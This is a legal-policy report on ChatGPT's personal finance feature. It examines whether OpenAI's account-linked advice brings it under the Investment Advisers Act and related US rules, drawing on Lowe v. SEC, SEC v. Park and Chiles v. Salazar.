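# ChatGPT's Personal Finance Feature and US Financial Regulation

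## What does the finance feature do, and which rules could apply to it?

Finances in ChatGPT ("the finance feature") connects a user's bank, card, loan and investment accounts to ChatGPT, the chatbot of the US company OpenAI. ChatGPT can then use the user's balances and transactions to answer questions such as where last month's money went, how to pay down a credit card, or how a portfolio divides between shares and bonds. OpenAI launched the feature on 15 May 2026 for subscribers on its most expensive plan and had extended it to free users by early October. It is available only in the United States.

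People were asking ChatGPT about money well before the finance feature launched. OpenAI's launch announcement, *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), reports that more than 200 million people a month come to it for budgeting, investment questions and financial planning. But the chatbot lacked their financial data. In American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*, Dylan Lerner, a banking analyst at the research firm Javelin Strategy, explained that a chatbot without account access had to ask about every dollar of a person's financial life before it could tailor its advice. "That friction has largely disappeared," Lerner said.

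No single US statute covers financial advice. Different laws and agencies govern firms that recommend shares for pay, credit counsellors and tax preparers, and separate rules cover the bank data behind the advice. Congress wrote most of these laws for specialised businesses. ChatGPT covers several of their subjects in one conversation, so which rules apply depends largely on what the product does.

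### From bank login to dashboard

The user opens Finances in the ChatGPT sidebar and selects "Get started", or types a request to connect accounts into any conversation. ChatGPT then sends the user to Plaid, a data aggregator, which collects account data from banks with the customer's permission and passes it to apps. *Finances in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for the feature, describes the next steps. The user signs in through Plaid, picks the financial institutions and chooses which accounts to share. Some banks add a step, such as entering a one-time code, accepting updated terms, or turning on data sharing with outside companies. ChatGPT then syncs and categorizes the data, which usually takes a few minutes but occasionally takes several hours. After that, the accounts sync automatically.

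With Plaid, OpenAI doesn't have to build a separate connection to every bank. Plaid connects to more than 12,000 institutions and serves over 9,000 apps and services. Open banking lets consumers have their bank share account data with other companies. In the United States, section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data and is the basis of the federal open banking rule.

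A Plaid representative told American Banker that the OpenAI connection works like every other one the company runs, with encrypted links carrying the data to ChatGPT for specific purposes and only with the consumer's consent. That account covers the transfer but not what OpenAI does with the data afterwards, which depends on OpenAI's terms and the user's settings. Lerner asked about this on launch day: "What data will the AI model see, retain and consume?"

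Once the data has arrived, the user sees a dashboard with panels for spending by category, upcoming payments, subscriptions, household bills, net worth, daily changes in the user's shareholdings, and the split of the user's portfolio across shares, bonds, funds, cash and crypto. A panel appears only when ChatGPT has enough data to fill it.

Users can ask questions from that page or in an ordinary chat. When a question relates to the user's money, ChatGPT can draw on the linked accounts and may cite the data it used. The prompts that OpenAI suggests range from look-ups ("What subscriptions am I paying for?") to requests for a recommendation, such as how much cash to keep in checking or how to pay off card debt. This difference matters legally because telling users what they should do next is advice, while reporting their own totals to them is bookkeeping.

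ChatGPT can also save what OpenAI calls financial memories. These are facts and goals that the user mentions in conversation and that a bank could not supply, such as a loan from parents, rent split with a partner, or a plan to buy a car early next year. ChatGPT uses them in later answers, and the user can view or delete them. A human financial planner gathers similar information in a first interview with a client.

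Users can separately connect their credit record from Experian, one of the three large US credit bureaus, without linking a bank account. After they fill out Experian's identity form and authorize access, ChatGPT shows their credit report and VantageScore 3.0, a credit score between 300 and 850 that some lenders use. Both update monthly. The check is a soft inquiry, so it does not lower the score.

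### What ChatGPT can see, and what it cannot do

ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and liabilities in linked accounts. It cannot see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts. According to the help page, it cannot move money, pay bills, place trades, change retirement contributions, open or close accounts, or file taxes.

The feature's picture of a person's finances depends on the data each bank sends. OpenAI warns that an institution may share balances but not full transaction history, interest rates or due dates. Spending figures can also be wrong if the software counts a transfer between accounts, a card payment or a duplicate pending charge as spending. A user can ask which transactions went into a figure and correct them.

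Because the finance feature is read-only, the laws on executing payments and trades are mostly not relevant, which leaves regulators to consider the advice and the data. Not every OpenAI product has this limit. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a separate agent called ChatGPT Work became able in August to operate some websites where the user has signed in, with a confirmation step before any payment. OpenAI's examples were errands such as booking an appointment or choosing a utility plan, not banking.

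### Who has it, and who helped to build it

The rollout went from the most expensive plan to the free one in exactly twenty weeks.

- **15 May 2026:** a preview for US subscribers to Pro, on the web and on iPhones. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account* gave the price of that plan as $200 a month.
- **25 June:** the cheaper Plus plan, and Android phones. The launch announcement carries this date; the release notes list the same step under 26 June.
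- **21 September:** credit reports and scores from Experian, for Plus and Pro.
- **2 October:** the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. The help page now describes both the Plaid and the Experian connection without distinguishing between plans.

The last step brought the feature to Free and Go, the plans on which OpenAI runs advertising. These users pay OpenAI a small subscription fee or none, but their use of the feature may bring it advertising revenue. Who pays, and for what, matters under more than one of the statutes below.

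A month before the launch, OpenAI bought Hiro Finance, a start-up with an AI tool for personal finance, to hire its staff. The Next Web reported that Hiro closed its service on 20 April and deleted all user data by 13 May, and that its founder, Ethan Bloch, moved to OpenAI with a team of about ten. Bloch had earlier sold the savings company Digit for more than $200 million. OpenAI said the team's expertise had been useful for the launch but did not say how much of the product the team had built. About six months before buying Hiro, OpenAI had bought an investment app called Roi.

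OpenAI plans to let users act on ChatGPT's financial answers, and its launch announcement lists Intuit, which owns the tax software TurboTax and the credit site Credit Karma, as a partner for this. In one example, a user gets a credit card recommendation, learns the odds of approval and submits the application. In another, a user asks about the tax on a share sale, gets an estimate and then has a session with a local tax expert, all inside ChatGPT. The help page so far lists only Plaid and Experian as connections. If the Intuit services arrive as described, OpenAI will be an intermediary between consumers and the firms that want their business, and it will matter much more whether anyone pays for a recommendation.

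Rivals offer much the same feature through the same aggregator, Plaid. Plaid (2026) announced on 9 April that users of the AI search company Perplexity could link bank, card and loan accounts. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, opened a read-only feature to paying US subscribers on 5 November.

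### Two answers to one question

With the launch, OpenAI published two sample answers that show how linking accounts changes ChatGPT's response. Both answer the same request for a plan to save a little more over the next few months.

Without linked accounts, ChatGPT replies with advice general enough for a newspaper to print for all its readers. It suggests picking a specific target and cutting back on takeout, forgotten subscriptions and impulse purchases. It also suggests setting up an automatic transfer on payday ($75 a week comes to about $900 in three months) and selling things you no longer use.

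When accounts are linked, the reply opens with the user's $110,000 salary and a table of their spending between 1 February and 9 May. It then sets limits of $450 a month for dining, $300 for shopping, $400 for transportation, and $125 to $150 a week for groceries. It lists the shops where the user tends to spend, estimates total savings of about $705 a month, and tells the user to automate a $500 transfer to savings before anything else. This is personalized advice, meaning a recommendation fitted to one person's accounts, goals or circumstances rather than general information given to everyone.

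However, the figures in the personalized answer are inconsistent. The period from 1 February to 9 May is 98 days, or a little over 3.2 months. Dividing the spending in each category by the number of months gives a monthly average, and a user who kept to the proposed limit would save the difference between that average and the limit each month.

| Category | Spent, 1 Feb–9 May | Average per month | Proposed limit per month | Saving that follows | Saving the answer counts |
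|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining | $1,620 | $503 | $450 | $53 | $200 |
| Shopping | $1,250 | $388 | $300 | $88 | $200 |
| Transportation | $1,450 | $450 | $400 | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries | $2,150 | $668 | $543–$652 | $16–$124 | $125 |
| Subscriptions | $420 | $130 | cancel one or two | $30 | $30 |
| **Total** | **$6,890** | **$2,140** | | **$237–$345** | **$705** |

The limits would free at most about half of the savings promised in the answer, and less than the recommended $500 automatic transfer. They would save more than the averages suggest if this person's spending had been rising, but the answer includes no month-by-month figures to show whether it was. The shortfall may do no harm on a salary of $110,000, but an automatic transfer set too high can cause an overdraft for someone who lives close to a zero balance.

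One sample is little evidence of how often such errors occur, but it does show a risk of moving from general to personalized advice. The generic answer could hardly contain this kind of error, because it includes no figures about the user. The personalized answer includes an exact sum and an instruction to act on it, and it reads as if someone had studied the accounts.

### Which statute could reach which question

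Comparisons with human advisers usually start from fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act in the client's best interest, with care and loyalty. This duty comes with a legal status or relationship, and many people who talk to customers about money do not owe it. The Next Web therefore oversimplifies when it says that a human financial adviser has this obligation and ChatGPT does not. The most relevant status here is investment adviser, meaning a person who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about securities. OpenAI states that ChatGPT is neither a fiduciary nor a registered investment adviser, but a company's description of itself does not determine its legal status.

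Federal law mostly divides oversight of financial advice by subject. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees advice on securities, which include shares, bonds and funds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010, which covers consumer financial services including financial advice to individuals, credit counselling and help with managing debts. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) deals with paid tax return preparers.

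Other rules apply regardless of what the user asks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive conduct by most companies outside banking. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 governs the privacy and security of customer data at financial institutions, which include many firms that are not banks. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act concerns how that data leaves the bank. States have their own consumer protection and securities laws, and some have a dedicated financial regulator, such as the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS).

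A single question can fall into several of these categories. Someone who asks whether to use $10,000 of savings to pay down a credit card or buy an index fund wants advice on both a debt and a security, and a full answer would also touch on tax. A human professional can decline the part outside their licence, but ChatGPT will usually answer all of it in one reply. The table below lists the main federal law that could apply to each type of question. Each law applies only if OpenAI or its activities meet that law's definitions.

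| The user asks about | Statute that could reach the answer | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| A budget | Consumer Financial Protection Act, as financial advice to an individual | CFPB |
| Paying down debt | Consumer Financial Protection Act, as credit counselling or debt management | CFPB |
| Which credit card to get | Consumer Financial Protection Act; also the FTC Act if a paid placement passes for neutral advice | CFPB, FTC |
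| A credit score | Fair Credit Reporting Act, on access to and use of the credit report | CFPB, FTC |
| Tax | Internal Revenue Code, if the help amounts to preparing a substantial part of a return for pay | IRS |
| A fund or share | Investment Advisers Act of 1940 | SEC; state securities regulators for most smaller advisers |

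## Does this advice make OpenAI an investment adviser?

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 would affect OpenAI more than any other statute in the table above, because an investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty and usually has to register. No court or agency has decided whether the Act covers the finance feature. The closest guides are a 1987 SEC staff paper and two court cases, one about newsletters and one about a stock-picking website. Together they support treating OpenAI as an adviser when ChatGPT recommends securities to paying subscribers based on their linked accounts. The best counterarguments are that ChatGPT is only a tool and that its answers are protected speech.

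### What the Act counts as an adviser

Section 202(a)(11) of the Act defines an investment adviser as any person who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or about whether to invest in, buy or sell them. The advice may be given directly or through publications. The definition also covers anyone who issues analyses or reports on securities for compensation as part of a regular business. Companies count as persons, so the definition can apply to OpenAI whether or not software can be an adviser.

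The main guide to these words is Release IA-1092 of 1987, the SEC's *Applicability of the Investment Advisers Act to Financial Planners, Pension Consultants*. The SEC's staff wrote it with the association of state securities regulators because about 40 states had their own adviser laws, most of them similar to the federal one. It deals with people who mixed securities advice with other help: financial planners who also covered insurance and tax, consultants to pension plans, and agents who paid the bills and invested the income of athletes and entertainers. ChatGPT mixes subjects in much the same way. The release gives the staff's opinion, which a court is free to reject, but the SEC would probably start with it.

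SEC staff break the definition of an investment adviser into three elements. The person must give advice or issue reports about securities, be in the business of doing so, and do it for compensation. Anyone who meets all three is an investment adviser unless an exclusion applies.

Most of the exclusions don't help OpenAI. They cover banks, brokers who charge nothing extra for advice, and people who advise only on US government securities. Lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers are also excluded if their advice is solely incidental to their profession. The SEC staff does not extend that exclusion to other occupations, so OpenAI could not rely on it by arguing that investment advice is incidental to running a chatbot. The remaining options are the exclusion for publishers and an exemption by SEC order.

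### Compensation from subscribers, and from everyone else

The compensation element is easy to meet for paying users. The SEC staff counts any economic benefit as compensation, including commissions on products the client buys, and does not require a separate charge for the advice. A single fee for a bundle of services is enough. A Plus or Pro subscription is such a fee, since it covers the finance feature along with help with code, letters and homework.

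Whether OpenAI receives compensation for advising free users is a harder question. They pay nothing, but OpenAI runs advertising on the Free and Go plans. The commission example suggests that compensation need not come from the client, since an insurer or fund company often pays the commission. On that view, advertising revenue from someone who asks ChatGPT about investments is also an economic benefit.

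OpenAI could reply that a commission is tied to the advice in a way that advertising revenue is not. A planner on commission earns money only if the client buys, while an advertiser pays for the user's attention and would pay the same if the question had nothing to do with finance. The statute requires that advice be given "for compensation", which suggests that the payment is in exchange for the advice. The distinction seems reasonable as long as advertisers have no connection with the financial answers. It would be much weaker if a fund company paid OpenAI whenever a user followed a recommendation.

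The dispute over whether advertising counts as compensation may not matter much, because the definition applies to the company and not to each conversation. If Plus and Pro subscriptions make OpenAI a paid adviser, it is one regardless of how advertising is treated. It would still be unclear whether free users are clients too, though it would be odd if two people with the same financial accounts got the same answer from the same software and only one of them had an adviser.

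### How much advice makes a business

SEC staff set a low bar for being "in the business" of giving advice. Advising need not be a company's main activity, or any particular share of its activity, so a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot could still meet it. How often the company gives advice is a factor but is not decisive.

According to the SEC staff, a person is in the business if any one of these is true:

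- The person holds himself out as an investment adviser or as someone who provides investment advice.
- The person receives a clearly definable charge for advice about securities, or is paid when the client carries out the advice.
- The person gives specific investment advice on anything other than "rare, isolated and non-periodic" occasions.

OpenAI would contest the first test, and the second is hard to apply today because the price is bundled. The third is the serious problem because it depends only on what ChatGPT tells people and how often. More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money. If one in a thousand received specific advice on a security, that would be 200,000 people a month. Many of these users have not linked an account, and OpenAI has not published how often ChatGPT names a fund or share. But at this scale, ChatGPT's answers would have to be extraordinarily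 cautious for specific advice to count as rare and isolated.

"Specific" advice includes recommendations, analyses or reports about a particular security or a category of securities. The staff's examples of categories are industrial development bonds, mutual funds and medical technology stocks. Telling a client what percentage of their assets to put into high-yield bonds or growth stock funds also counts as specific, but a general suggestion to spread money across securities, life insurance and tangible assets does not.

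So asset allocation can be investment advice even when it names no company or fund. If ChatGPT replied "put 70% in stock funds and 30% in bond funds", the SEC staff would treat that the same way as a stock pick, though a cautious designer might prefer it to one.

The remaining element, advice about securities, is broader still. It includes comparing securities in general with some other use of the money, so a user who asks whether to invest a bonus or leave it in a savings account is asking for advice about securities. An occasional general answer, though, might not put the adviser "in the business". The staff also thinks that helping a client choose an investment manager can count as advice about securities. It has been more lenient with firms that only passed on several managers' names at a client's request, without recommending any of them.

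Splitting the service into parts would not do much to keep OpenAI from being an investment adviser. The SEC staff gives the example of a planner who offers only generic advice in that role but recommends particular securities while working for a broker, and it considers both activities together. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not rely on keeping the Finances dashboard free of recommendations if ChatGPT named funds in an ordinary chat that drew on the same accounts.

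### Why a newsletter writer was not an adviser

If ChatGPT meets the basic definition of an investment adviser, OpenAI would next argue that it is a kind of publisher and therefore excluded. The leading case on the publisher exclusion is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), which involved an unsympathetic publisher.

Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm in New York. He was convicted of offences including misappropriating a client's funds, tampering with evidence to hide a fraud on a client, and stealing from a bank. In 1981 the SEC revoked the firm's registration and barred Lowe from working with any investment adviser, but he kept publishing newsletters. The main one had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers and recommended particular stocks to buy, sell or hold. Lowe promised two issues a month but published eight in fifteen months. The SEC sued to stop him from publishing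 the newsletters.

All eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part ruled for Lowe. Five of them held that his newsletters fell within the exclusion for a "bona fide" publication "of general and regular circulation". The Court read "bona fide" to mean genuine, in the sense of offering disinterested comment rather than promotion by someone with a stake in the stock. The newsletters did not come out on schedule, but the Court still considered them "regular" because Lowe had not timed the issues to particular market events.

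The majority had several reasons for distinguishing personalized advice from published advice. The SEC's study of investment counsel, made before Congress wrote the Act, left out firms that advised only through publications. A House report on the bill stressed the personalized character of advisers' services, and the Act repeatedly refers to "clients", never to subscribers. The majority also thought that the main dangers, fraud and overreaching, come with personal dealings and not with publications sold openly to everyone. Finally, making publishers register would have come close to licensing the press, which the First Amendment forbids in almost all circumstances. The Court avoided the constitutional question by reading the exclusion broadly.

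The U.S. Supreme Court said Lowe's readers got no "individualized advice attuned to any specific portfolio". The protection lasts only while communications stay "entirely impersonal". In a footnote, the Court noted that the SEC had failed to show that Lowe had authority over subscribers' money, that they had delegated decisions to him, or that he had dealt with them individually about investments.

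Lowe's newsletter also advertised a telephone hotline that subscribers could call for current information. The trial court let Lowe keep publishing but barred him from giving subscribers information by telephone, by individual letter or in person. That restriction is especially relevant to a chatbot, which answers users individually, but the Supreme Court never ruled on it because Lowe did not challenge it.

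The case also shows that an SEC interpretation may carry little weight. The SEC relied on a reading of the publisher's exclusion that it had first set out in 1977. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to defer to that reading because it came 37 years after Congress passed the Act. The SEC issued Release IA-1092 another ten years later, in 1987.

### From newsletters to chat rooms

Fifteen years later, the SEC sued Yun Soo Oh Park, a stock picker known online as Tokyo Joe. He had about 3,800 paying members by May 1999. Membership cost $100 and included stock picks by email. From June, members could pay another $100 a month to talk with Park in his website's chat room. The SEC alleged that Park told members to buy shares he was selling, and that he took undisclosed payment for promoting a company's stock.

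Park asked the court to dismiss the Advisers Act charges, arguing that he had never tailored advice to anyone. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused in *SEC v. Park* (2000). Judge Charles Kocoras found that Park met the basic definition of an investment adviser and so needed an exclusion. The publisher's exclusion might not apply, because the picks were allegedly neither disinterested nor "regular" in the Supreme Court's sense. The advice might also be personalized, since Park emailed members individually and answered their questions in the chat room. Kocoras also suggested that Park might have tailored the advice to the type of person who subscribes to a stock-picking website.

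*Park* establishes that the publisher's exclusion does not automatically cover investment advice sold on a website, and that answering individual questions counts against the person who claims the exclusion. But the court had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true, and the case never reached trial. Much of the court's reasoning also rests on the secret trading and the paid promotion, which have no obvious counterpart in the finance feature.

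Park and his company settled, agreeing to give up $324,934 in gains and pay $429,696 in penalties without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Investment Executive's *SEC settles with Internet advisor*. Richard Walker, then the SEC's enforcement director, said that people in the business of giving investment advice online "may take on the same duties and responsibilities as other investment advisors".

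State securities law also draws on *Lowe*. A comment on a state securities act, published by the Maine Legislature, quotes the Supreme Court's distinction between personalized investment advice and nonpersonalized publishing.

The SEC can bring some cases without showing that the defendant is an investment adviser. *Was this whiz kid an investment adviser* (2016), an article on a California corporate law blog, discusses a complaint about another paid chat room and two stock-alert services. The SEC alleged violations of Rule 10b-5, the general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities, which applies to anyone. That rule requires deception, so it would be of little use if ChatGPT merely gave poor advice. Adviser status matters most when advice is careless or conflicted but not fraudulent.

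### What linked accounts do to the publisher argument

When a user has not linked accounts, OpenAI has some basis for arguing that it is a publisher, because ChatGPT's generic answers resemble newspaper advice. But a chat reply does not fit the idea of a publication well. It has no issues or circulation, and ChatGPT writes it for one reader in response to that reader's question.

When users link their accounts, the comparison with Lowe's newsletters mostly fails. The U.S. Supreme Court protected the newsletters because they did not respond to any specific portfolio, whereas the finance feature is designed to respond to the user's own. OpenAI promotes this, saying that connecting accounts, goals and earlier conversations makes the guidance "more personal and complete". In *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance*, Will Robinson, Plaid's chief technology officer, described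 the answers as "tailored to their actual financial picture, beyond generic guidance" (Robinson, 2026). He doesn't speak for OpenAI, but his description would help the SEC argue that the advice is personalized.

| | Lowe's newsletter | Park's website | ChatGPT with linked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the same text | Thousands of subscribers | Thousands of members | One user |
| Answers individual questions | Not in the newsletter; a separate hotline took calls | Yes, in the chat room | Yes |
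| Sees the reader's investments | No | Not alleged | Yes |
| Stake in the recommendation | None found | Secret trading and paid promotion alleged | Depends on what partners and advertisers pay for |
| Publisher's exclusion | Applies | Not established when the case settled | No ruling |

The exclusion could cover a company that gave only generic answers, but OpenAI may not be able to keep it for its generic answers alone. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Congress did not mean to exempt material that advisers hand out as a normal part of serving their clients. If the account-based service makes OpenAI an adviser, the Act may also cover a general explanation of index funds that ChatGPT gives to the same user.

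### The case for a tool rather than an adviser

OpenAI's better arguments are about the basic definition of an investment adviser. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, and users decide what to do with it. Search engines and spreadsheets aren't registered as investment advisers just because some people use them to choose shares. When the Act was written, investment counsel were people who took on clients and formed opinions about their affairs. No one at OpenAI forms an opinion about a user's portfolio or knows that the user has asked about it.

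This argument is fairly strong for ChatGPT as a whole but much weaker for a feature built for personal finance. Unlike a spreadsheet company, OpenAI collects its customers' share holdings and offers to answer questions about them. It had more than 50 finance professionals evaluate the feature and grade its answers to difficult questions, which suggests that it expected people to use those answers as financial guidance. ChatGPT's users start the conversation, but this doesn't distinguish it from a human adviser, whose clients also ask questions. The subscribers who used Lowe's hotline also placed the calls themselves.

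A related argument compares ChatGPT to a retirement calculator, which works out a balance from a savings rate and an assumed return. The result may well influence an investment decision, but few people would say that the calculator had advised them. ChatGPT also processes numbers that the user supplies and can correct.

The calculator comparison fits part of what the feature does. Adding up the value of someone's funds, or showing how a portfolio would look after a 20% fall in share prices, is calculation. But with a calculator, the user picks the question, the formula and usually the assumptions, then decides what the result means. ChatGPT can make all those choices itself and finish with a recommendation. In OpenAI's sample savings plan, the $450 limit on dining came from the model's judgment of what was realistic, not from a formula. The Act can also cover advice given by software. Robo-advisers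 are registered investment advisers that give advice mainly through software, and having a program select the portfolio doesn't exempt them from registration.

A robo-adviser typically uses a questionnaire to match each client to a portfolio that its staff designed in advance. OpenAI, by contrast, did not design or approve the portfolio that ChatGPT suggests to a given user, and may be unable to predict it. A court might find that this takes OpenAI outside the definition of an investment adviser if it thinks of advice as a person's considered opinion, but would probably be more worried by it if it thinks of the Act as protection for the person who receives the advice.

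OpenAI can also point out that it does not call itself an adviser. Its launch page describes the feature as "not a replacement for professional financial advice", and its terms contain further disclaimers. But in the SEC staff's reading, presenting itself as an adviser is only one of three ways a company can be in the business of giving investment advice, and regularly giving specific advice is enough on its own. The disclaimers may still influence a court that is unsure whether users reasonably saw the answers as advice.

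These arguments make it unlikely that OpenAI becomes an investment adviser just because ChatGPT explains what a bond is. They are much less convincing when ChatGPT tells a subscriber who has linked a brokerage account what to sell.

### Free speech after *Chiles*

The First Amendment argument could strengthen the most, because the Supreme Court changed the law around it in March 2026. Lowe won without a constitutional ruling, but three justices thought that the Act did cover newsletters and that using it to ban an unregistered person from publishing them violated the First Amendment. Justice Byron White, writing for the three, needed a way to distinguish regulating a profession from regulating speech.

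White's answer depended on whether the speaker has a personal relationship with the client. Someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and exercises judgment in light of that client's needs is practising a profession, and the government may require a licence, as it does for law or medicine. Without such a relationship, a licensing rule becomes a restriction on speech. By this test, the finance feature is close to professional practice, especially once a user has linked accounts and saved financial memories. OpenAI could answer that White meant a speaker directly acquainted with the client's circumstances, and that a language model does not have that kind of acquaintance with its users.

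The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) casts doubt on White's test. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado, which prohibits therapy that tries to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. She only talks with clients. Colorado argued that its law regulated treatment and affected speech only incidentally. The Court disagreed, eight to one. It found that the law, as applied to Chiles, regulated what she said and allowed one viewpoint while forbidding the other. The majority reasoned that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it a treatment.

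The majority also repeated that professional speech is not a separate category with weaker protection. It recognised two situations in which the government has more freedom to regulate professionals: when it requires them to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, and when it regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally.

OpenAI could argue that requiring it to register as an investment adviser would regulate its speech. A human adviser with authority over an account places trades, which is conduct, but the finance feature is read-only and gives the user only words. A requirement to register before providing those words would apply because they are about securities. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Chiles* that laws regulating speech by its content generally face strict scrutiny. Under that test, which few laws survive, the government must show a compelling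 interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

One of several replies is that the Advisers Act treats advice to buy and advice to sell the same way, whereas Colorado's law favoured one viewpoint. In a concurrence that Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would raise a "different and more difficult question". She was discussing health care, but the Advisers Act is a law of this kind. Her concurrence is a limited defence of the Act, though, because the other six justices in the majority did not join it and would have been a majority without her and Sotomayor.

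The government's stronger reply is that the majority distinguished licensing from censorship. It noted that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with the qualifications a person needs to enter a profession, and an interest in qualifications does not let a state dictate a professional's point of view. Registering as an adviser does not commit anyone to a view on index funds. Laws against fraud are also likely to survive a challenge, because the U.S. Supreme Court lists fraud among the traditional exceptions to First Amendment protection. OpenAI would therefore have a better chance of defeating a rule about what ChatGPT may recommend than of defeating registration, disclosure or anti-fraud duties.

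Commentators disagree about how far *Chiles* reaches. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argues that the decision stops legislatures from treating a ban on certain AI recommendations as regulation of business conduct. The opinion column *Occupational licensing has a First Amendment problem* (QOSHE, 2026) predicts serious trouble for a set of little-known licensing statutes. *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) also predicts effects beyond conversion therapy, mainly on laws about medical practice. *When professional speech loses its regulatory guardrails and patient protections weaken* (Daily Journal) criticizes the Court for overlooking the many ways government regulates professional speech to protect patients and clients.

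Chiles was also a person expressing her own views, whereas software generates ChatGPT's answers and nobody at OpenAI has read them. OpenAI could argue that it speaks by training the model, or that users have a right to receive the information. The Court did not have to consider either argument in *Chiles*. For now, the decision gives OpenAI a serious defence instead of a weak one, but a court could accept the whole opinion and still require an adviser to register.

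### One user, three questions

To illustrate the test, suppose a Plus subscriber has linked a credit card, a workplace retirement account and an $80,000 brokerage account that includes $48,000 of shares in their employer. In one evening, the subscriber asks ChatGPT three things.

If a user asks ChatGPT to "help me cut my dining bill," it looks at the card transactions and proposes a monthly limit. This is personalized advice for a paying customer, but the Advisers Act does not apply because the advice isn't about securities. That remains true if ChatGPT also suggests putting the money saved into a bank savings account. But if it suggests a money market fund, which can look almost the same to a saver, it has recommended a category of security that the SEC staff lists by name.

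**"Is my portfolio too concentrated?"** Here the result depends on how ChatGPT answers.

| Possible answer | Likely treatment under the 1987 release |
|---|---|
| Your employer's shares make up 60% of the account. | Mostly arithmetic, though the SEC could call it a report about a specific security |
| Think about spreading your money across securities, insurance and property. | General allocation, so not specific advice |
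| Aim for 60% in stock funds, 30% in bond funds and 10% in a money market fund. | Specific advice, because it sets percentages for categories of securities |
| Sell $40,000 of your employer's shares, to bring them down to 10%. | Specific advice about one security |

A plain "yes" would probably also be advice in this context. The user has one large holding, so telling them that their portfolio is too concentrated can only mean that they should own less of that holding. ChatGPT without linked accounts would be less like an adviser on this question than on any of the others, because it could explain concentration but could not know that the user's portfolio was too concentrated.

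**"Which fund should I buy in my retirement account?"** If ChatGPT names a fund, it has given specific investment advice. The publisher's exclusion is also weakest here, because the answer is based on one person's account. OpenAI's remaining defences are that it only supplies a tool and that the First Amendment protects the answer.

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on workplace retirement plans, is also relevant because of the retirement account. It makes a person a fiduciary if they give investment advice about plan money for direct or indirect compensation. A 1975 Labor Department regulation narrows this definition with five conditions. The person must (1) advise on the value of investments or whether to buy or sell them, (2) on a regular basis, (3) under a mutual agreement or understanding (4) that the advice will be a primary basis for investment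 decisions, and (5) tailor the advice to the plan's needs. The tax code has a parallel definition for individual retirement accounts, which people open outside work.

In 2024 the Labor Department adopted a broader rule that could have covered one-off recommendations, such as advice to move savings out of a workplace plan. Two federal courts in Texas suspended it before it took effect. The department dropped its appeal in November 2025, which left the 1975 test in force at the start of 2026.

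Under that test, a single question about a fund probably creates no fiduciary duty, because the advice is not regular and there may be no mutual understanding that the user will rely on it. The argument for a duty is stronger if the subscriber keeps the account linked and asks every few months what to change. OpenAI would still dispute the mutual understanding, since it disclaims fiduciary status in its terms. ERISA also has a stricter category, the "investment manager" to whom a plan delegates control of its assets. The SEC staff notes that only registered advisers, banks and insurers can fill this role. ChatGPT falls well outside the category while the feature remains read-only.

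## What would OpenAI owe its users if it were a registered adviser?

If OpenAI were an investment adviser, it would owe its users a fiduciary duty under section 206 of the Advisers Act, whether or not it had registered. Registering adds procedures that let the SEC check how a firm meets the duty: public filings, a compliance program, records of advice and limits on advertising. OpenAI could meet some of these obligations more easily than older automated advisers, because ChatGPT can see a client's accounts and ask follow-up questions. Others would be hard to meet, because they work best when a firm knows what its software will recommend, and OpenAI doesn't know this about ChatGPT.

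### Where OpenAI would register

Congress divided advisers between the SEC and the states in 1996, mainly by size. According to the SEC's *Exemption for Certain Investment Advisers Operating Through the Internet* (2024), the SEC generally registers firms that manage more than $100 million or advise a registered fund, and the states supervise most of the rest. The finance feature fits this scheme badly because it is read-only. OpenAI manages nobody's investments, so it would count as a small adviser however many people ask ChatGPT about money.

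OpenAI would probably soon move from state to SEC registration. A state can require an out-of-state adviser to register once the adviser has had six clients there within 12 months, and OpenAI would pass that number almost everywhere. But an adviser that would have to register in at least 15 states may register with the SEC instead. This multi-state exemption looks like OpenAI's simplest route to SEC registration, since it depends only on having customers across the country. SEC registration overrides most state rules on registration, licensing and qualification, although states can still ask for copies of the federal filings.

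The internet adviser exemption in rule 203A-2(e) gives online advisers another route to SEC registration. Despite its name, it exempts a firm only from the ban on small advisers registering with the SEC, not from the Advisers Act. The SEC adopted the rule in 2002 and tightened it in 2024, with compliance due by 31 March 2025.

| Condition | Would ChatGPT meet it? |
|---|---|
| The firm advises more than one client, on an ongoing basis, through a working website, app or similar platform | Yes |
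| Software generates the advice | Yes |
| The advice uses personal information that each client supplies through the platform | Probably, though much of it arrives from banks through Plaid |
| No client gets investment advice from the firm in any other way | Yes, as long as no one at OpenAI adds to the advice |
| The firm declares on Form ADV, the public registration form, that it qualifies, and keeps records to show it | Yes, if OpenAI does the paperwork |

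Connecting accounts through Plaid seems close enough to supplying the information, because the user starts the connection inside ChatGPT and chooses which accounts to share. There is a small doubt because the user doesn't type in the data.

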